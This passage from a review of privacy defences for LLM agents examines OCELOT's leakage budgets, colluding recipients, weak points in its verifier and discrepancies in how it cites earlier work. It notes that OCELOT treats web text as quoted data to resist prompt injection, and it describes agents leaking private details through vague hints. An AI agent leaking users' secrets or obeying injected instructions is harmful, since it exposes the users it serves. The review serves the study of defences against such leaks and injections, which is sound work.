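Adding the ledger also reduced the estimator's success on OCELOT's own test set from 89.8% to 78.4%, because the estimator could only block messages or send them unchanged. The version of OCELOT with fixed rules succeeded 81.9% of the time and leaked less. Coarser messages probably explain much of the improvement, but this version also used more cautious charges, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The trained defender raised success to 91.3% and cut leakage from 1.07 to 0.31 bits.

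OCELOT also treats incoming text as quoted data, so that the agent won't follow instructions from a website. This explains much of its lead over the plain estimator in completed tasks. On the tasks in one test set that contained no malicious instructions, the two had nearly the same completion rates, 92.6% and 92.4%.

Results were somewhat worse on 200 tasks written by people and labelled independently of OCELOT's rules. Leakage rose to 0.61 bits, success fell to 85.4%, and the charges covered the leakage in 89.4% of cases before the margin. Checking a message typically took 0.2 seconds, and tasks took about 18% longer. The defender ran on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

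### Recipients that pool what they learn

All recipients draw on the same budget. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that limiting what each agent in a chain reveals separately does not limit what the whole chain reveals to the same degree.

In Xie and Li's tests of OCELOT, recipients could still guess the secret more often by pooling what they received. A single recipient guessed correctly 1.2% of the time, four colluding recipients 6.8% and eight 11.9%. Four colluding recipients guessed correctly 12.4% of the time under CaMeL and between 33.6% and 71.5% under the other defences.

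The chance of a correct guess can rise with the number of recipients without exceeding the 4.0-bit budget, which allows it to grow 16-fold. A success rate of 11.9% is within that limit if the recipients could have guessed at least 0.7% of the secrets beforehand.

### Linked details

According to the main text, adding the charges is valid if the parts of a message are independent once the secret is known. According to the appendix, no separate assumption is needed, because the researchers measured how much each part added to the ones before it.

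Independence alone would not be enough, because a second detail can reveal more to a recipient that has already seen the first, as in the earlier example with answers A, B and C. The charge for a detail therefore has to depend on earlier disclosures.

OCELOT takes its charges from a table that reflects the sample messages, not the individual user's history. The rules can set a joint charge for two details known to be strongly linked. But if a user's taxi rides and pharmacy orders together point to an illness, the charges account for this only if the samples or the rules included such a combination. The statistical guarantee also weakens as details accumulate. Each charge holds with 95% confidence. By the paper's formula, ten charges hold together with at least 50% confidence, and for twenty charges that minimum falls to zero.

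A single detail can also reveal two secrets, as when an email address contains both a name and a birth year. The verifier counts only the larger of the two leaks, which covers either secret alone but not both together.

### Later tasks and unforeseen facts

OCELOT sets its budget per task, so ten bookings can reveal up to 40 bits in total. It counts anything the agent saves to memory against the budget, but the services can also store the information they receive from each booking.

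*PlanTwin* (2026), another system for agents, instead gives each item of data a budget that carries over to later tasks. In a test with 58 tasks, these budgets were used up in all ten subject areas. The overall quality score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but in coding, where several tasks needed the same items, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520. A lasting budget therefore lowers quality most when a user repeatedly does the same kind of work.

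The rules for OCELOT's own test set cover 12 types of task and eight kinds of secret: names, birth dates, payment details, diagnoses, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers. They don't cover religion, salary or a pending divorce. If neither the defender nor the rules flag a sentence, it goes out unchanged and isn't counted against the budget. Xie and Li argue that gaps in the rules can only make the system too strict, but that is true only of text that the verifier flags but can't classify.

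OCELOT's own tests show that secrets can leak. The verifier accepted a wrong label for 1.7% of messages designed to hide or disguise a secret. The rate was 3.6% for types of task that the defender had not trained on, and 11.3% when the researchers removed the rules that search for missed parts.

Vague disclosures are especially hard to catch. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a shopping agent with pairs of users who wanted the same product but had different private lives. One user had described a spouse's gender transition, and the agent told the shop's assistant that the customer "is going through a personal transition". A language model that checked for disclosures missed many such hints. Even in conversations it passed as clean, an observer could tell which of the two users the agent was serving about 62% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

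OCELOT similarly generalises details, so its ledger has to count what a vague phrase still implies. He et al. instead train the agent to behave identically for both users. They mention OCELOT but didn't test it.

Even a correct ledger entry in bits doesn't measure harm, since a single bit can reveal whether someone is pregnant. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) points out that a tiny leak can be enough to convey the most damaging fact.

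### Problems with the comparisons

OCELOT had no known independent replication as of October 2026, and its descriptions of earlier work contain several discrepancies. The most important concerns the leakage estimator, which Xie and Li attribute to AgentDAM and test on 1,142 AgentDAM scenarios. *AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 246 tasks, in which a language model judges, yes or no, whether an agent leaked something. So it is unclear which estimator produced the fall from 52.6% to 7.2%.

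Some other descriptions don't match their sources either. Xie and Li describe *FlexGuard* as a privacy filter, but it scores content by how harmful it is, so its poor result is weak evidence about privacy filters. They also say the ConfAIde test has eight levels, but *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), which introduced it, lists four.

OCELOT cites *AgentLeak* (2026) as evidence that most leakage between agents builds up gradually. *AgentLeak*'s abstract instead emphasises that internal messages and shared memory reveal secrets that never appear in the final output. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) concludes that leakage is mainly direct or passed from one agent to another. If that is typical, recognising secrets and sending less detail will prevent more leakage than keeping a running total.

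### Other ledgers for agents

*Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey from June 2026, lists tracking a privacy budget over a whole session as an open problem. Two later systems show the drawbacks such a budget can have.

In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose among prepared messages and send the least revealing one that is sufficient for the task. To schedule a meeting, it might send one free time slot instead of the whole calendar. They measured how much more accurate an attacker became when it could read the agents' internal messages as well as the final result.

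| System | Improvement in the attacker's accuracy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted messages | 32.6 points | 37.3% |
| Least revealing message | 3.5 points | 56.7% |
| Least revealing message, with a ledger | 2.6 points | 47.3% |

As in OCELOT's tests, most of the privacy gain seems to have come from sending less detail. The ledger added a little more privacy but lowered task success by almost ten points. Xu and colleagues used language models with only seven or eight billion parameters, which may explain the low success rates. Their system also attaches conditions to each message, such as a ban on forwarding or storing it, whereas OCELOT has no such control after sending. These conditions work only where their system can enforce them, which excludes an airline's computers.

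*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimated charges with a proved limit. A small model on the user's computer reads a private document, while a larger cloud model helps write the answer without seeing the document. For each word, the local program calculates how far the document has shifted the probabilities from those based only on the cloud model's replies. It deducts that shift from the budget and stops using the document when the budget runs out. Because the program has both sets of probabilities, it doesn't need an estimate of how clever the recipient is.

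The leakage limit is proved, but useful answers need a large budget. In mathematics problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud model, a small local model solved 41% alone and 83% with the cloud model's help and no leakage limit. With budgets of up to 23 bits, accuracy stayed close to what the cloud model achieved without the numbers. A budget of 92 bits recovered about two-thirds of the improvement, but a random six-digit code contains 20 bits, so a 92-bit budget does not guarantee that such a code stays secret. Each further answer about the same document adds another full budget to the total.
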